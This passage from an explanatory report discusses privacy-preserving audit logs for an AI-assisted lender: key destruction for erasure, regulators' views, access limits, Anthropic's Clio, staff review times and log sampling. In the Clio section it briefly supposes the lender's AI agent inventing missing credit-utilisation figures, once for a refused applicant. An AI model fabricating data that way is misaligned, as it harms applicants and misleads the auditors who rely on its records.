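The lender can avoid this problem by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and calculating the chain from the encrypted version. In a toy example, the software uses the same hash function as before, which multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The software encrypts a score by adding a secret number that it uses only once.

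| Applicant | Score | Secret number | Encrypted score in the log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 530 | 417 | 947 | 74 |
| Next applicant | 612 | 250 | 862 | 22 |

To erase the refused applicant's data, the lender destroys the key, 417. The log still contains 947, so an auditor can recalculate 74 and then 22 and confirm that nobody has changed either entry. But without 417, nobody can tell what score 947 stands for. A real system would use a proper cipher and a long random key for each person, and would encrypt all the applicant's personal fields.

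The lender has to encrypt the data before calculating the fingerprint. If it calculated the fingerprint from readable data, and later deleted the data but kept the fingerprint, someone who knew the other fields could try the 60,600 possible combinations of income, missed payments and utilisation until one produced the same fingerprint.

Destroying a key also destroys evidence, and the chain can't show whether the motive was dishonest. A lender that had wrongly refused someone could destroy that person's key the day after they complained, and every fingerprint would still match. The lender should therefore destroy keys on a fixed schedule, record each destruction in the log, and keep the key of anyone who complains. An outside custodian could also hold copies of the keys until the period ends, but the lender would then have to make sure that those copies and any backups were destroyed too.

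Regulators have not clearly accepted key destruction as erasure. The closest guidance is about blockchains, shared records from which nobody can easily remove an entry. CNIL, the French data protection authority, said in 2018 that making blockchain data inaccessible by destroying the key comes close to the effect of erasure, but is not strictly erasure because the data still exists. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treated personal data as still personal when encrypted. It advised organisations, as a general rule, not to put personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles.

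A lender has less excuse than the users of a blockchain, because it controls its own log. It can store the encrypted fields, *c*, outside the chain and put only their fingerprint in it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ))

At the end of the period, the lender deletes both the encrypted fields and the key. The chain still works because H(cᵢ) remains. This is much closer to ordinary deletion, and destroying the key mainly protects against a forgotten backup. A regulator probably has little reason to object to the leftover fingerprint as long as nobody can link it to the applicant, so the lender should also remove her pseudonym and case number from the records it keeps.

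### Limiting who can look

Some questions can only be answered with the original data, but few readers need all of it. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

The lender could give its auditor pseudonymised records and leave the key with a privacy officer who never sees the log. If the auditor finds a suspicious refusal, they can together identify the applicant and ask her whether the figures were right. This arrangement protects everyone whose record raises no suspicion. It works badly if the auditor gets only a few records at a time, because unfair treatment of a group may be visible only across thousands of records.

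Storing records on the device also limits access, because someone has to go to the particular car or robot to read them. This suits a robot in a private home, where it may record visitors who never agreed to it. Winfield and colleagues explain that the higher levels of the IEEE's scale for the public and bystanders require warnings and information about what a system records. A warning at the door doesn't give visitors much choice, so limiting where the recording can go probably protects them more. However, a crash or fire may destroy the only copy, or new data may overwrite it.

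Anthropic built Clio to learn from conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few users, and a further check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts see only what is left, such as the share of conversations about building websites.

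In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual requests looked harmless, so a person reading a few of them might not have noticed anything wrong.

Clio can't be used to answer a question about one person. If the lender's agent regularly invented missing utilisation figures, a similar tool might produce a group called "estimates missing credit data", and the lender would know to investigate. If the agent did it only once, to the refused applicant, the minimum group size would hide her case from the analysts. Clio also needs the original conversations while it runs. It reduces the number of people who read them, but the company keeps them for less time only if it deletes them afterwards.

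### The staff in the log

The lender's record also contains personal data about an employee, officer 14, who confirmed the refusal four seconds after opening the case. Auditors need these review times, but a manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed and push them to review cases even less carefully.

CNIL's security guidance tells companies not to use such logs for other purposes, like counting employees' working hours. The European Court of Human Rights expects employers to give advance notice of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go.

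For most audits, the lender can report review times for a whole team. If officers confirm 60% of refusals within ten seconds, the review is not working, whoever they are. The auditor should be able to identify an officer only for a specific reason, such as suspected fraud, and line managers should not have access to individual times. Staff who know they are being timed may leave each case open for a minute while they do something else, so timing is better evidence when the lender doesn't reward or punish anyone for it.

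Employers can have good reasons to protect such logs. OpenAI pointed out in its November objection that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege, the protection for journalists' confidential work, over logs from a tool called ChatExplorer. This suggests that people find it easier to call a log harmless when it doesn't contain their own work. The Times could still be right about ChatGPT's users, whose chats OpenAI had to de-identify first.

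### Harms that set off no trigger

Recording only selected events helps protect privacy because most people never enter the log. But the log may not reveal a harm that nobody thought of when choosing the events.

The chatbot on the lender's website answers general questions and makes no decisions about anyone. The lender keeps a chat only if the software reports an error, the customer asks for a human, or someone becomes abusive. Suppose that in 1% of chats the chatbot wrongly says that a payment postponed by agreement can never count as missed. The customers are pleased with the answer, so none of the three conditions is met. In a month with 20,000 chats, 200 contain the bad advice, and the lender may have kept none of them.

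If it also kept a random twentieth of all chats, it would have 1,000, and about ten of them would contain the mistake. The chance that none would is below one in 10,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). It could delete the other 19,000. Someone would still have to read the sample and recognise the advice as wrong.

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs includes an example of an event trigger. According to the publishers, as Сизов reports, shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI introduced a tool that detected and recorded reproduced text in ChatGPT's answers. The tool was apparently useful, but it began only after somebody had complained, so it could not record earlier answers. For those, the publishers needed the ordinary chats that OpenAI had stored for other reasons, which is why the 88 million logs from before the tool was introduced mattered to them.

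Triggers therefore work well for saving detail about known dangers but poorly for discovering new ones. For a general chatbot, the lender could also keep a small random sample of logs, pseudonymise it, and delete it after six months unless someone reading it finds a fault.
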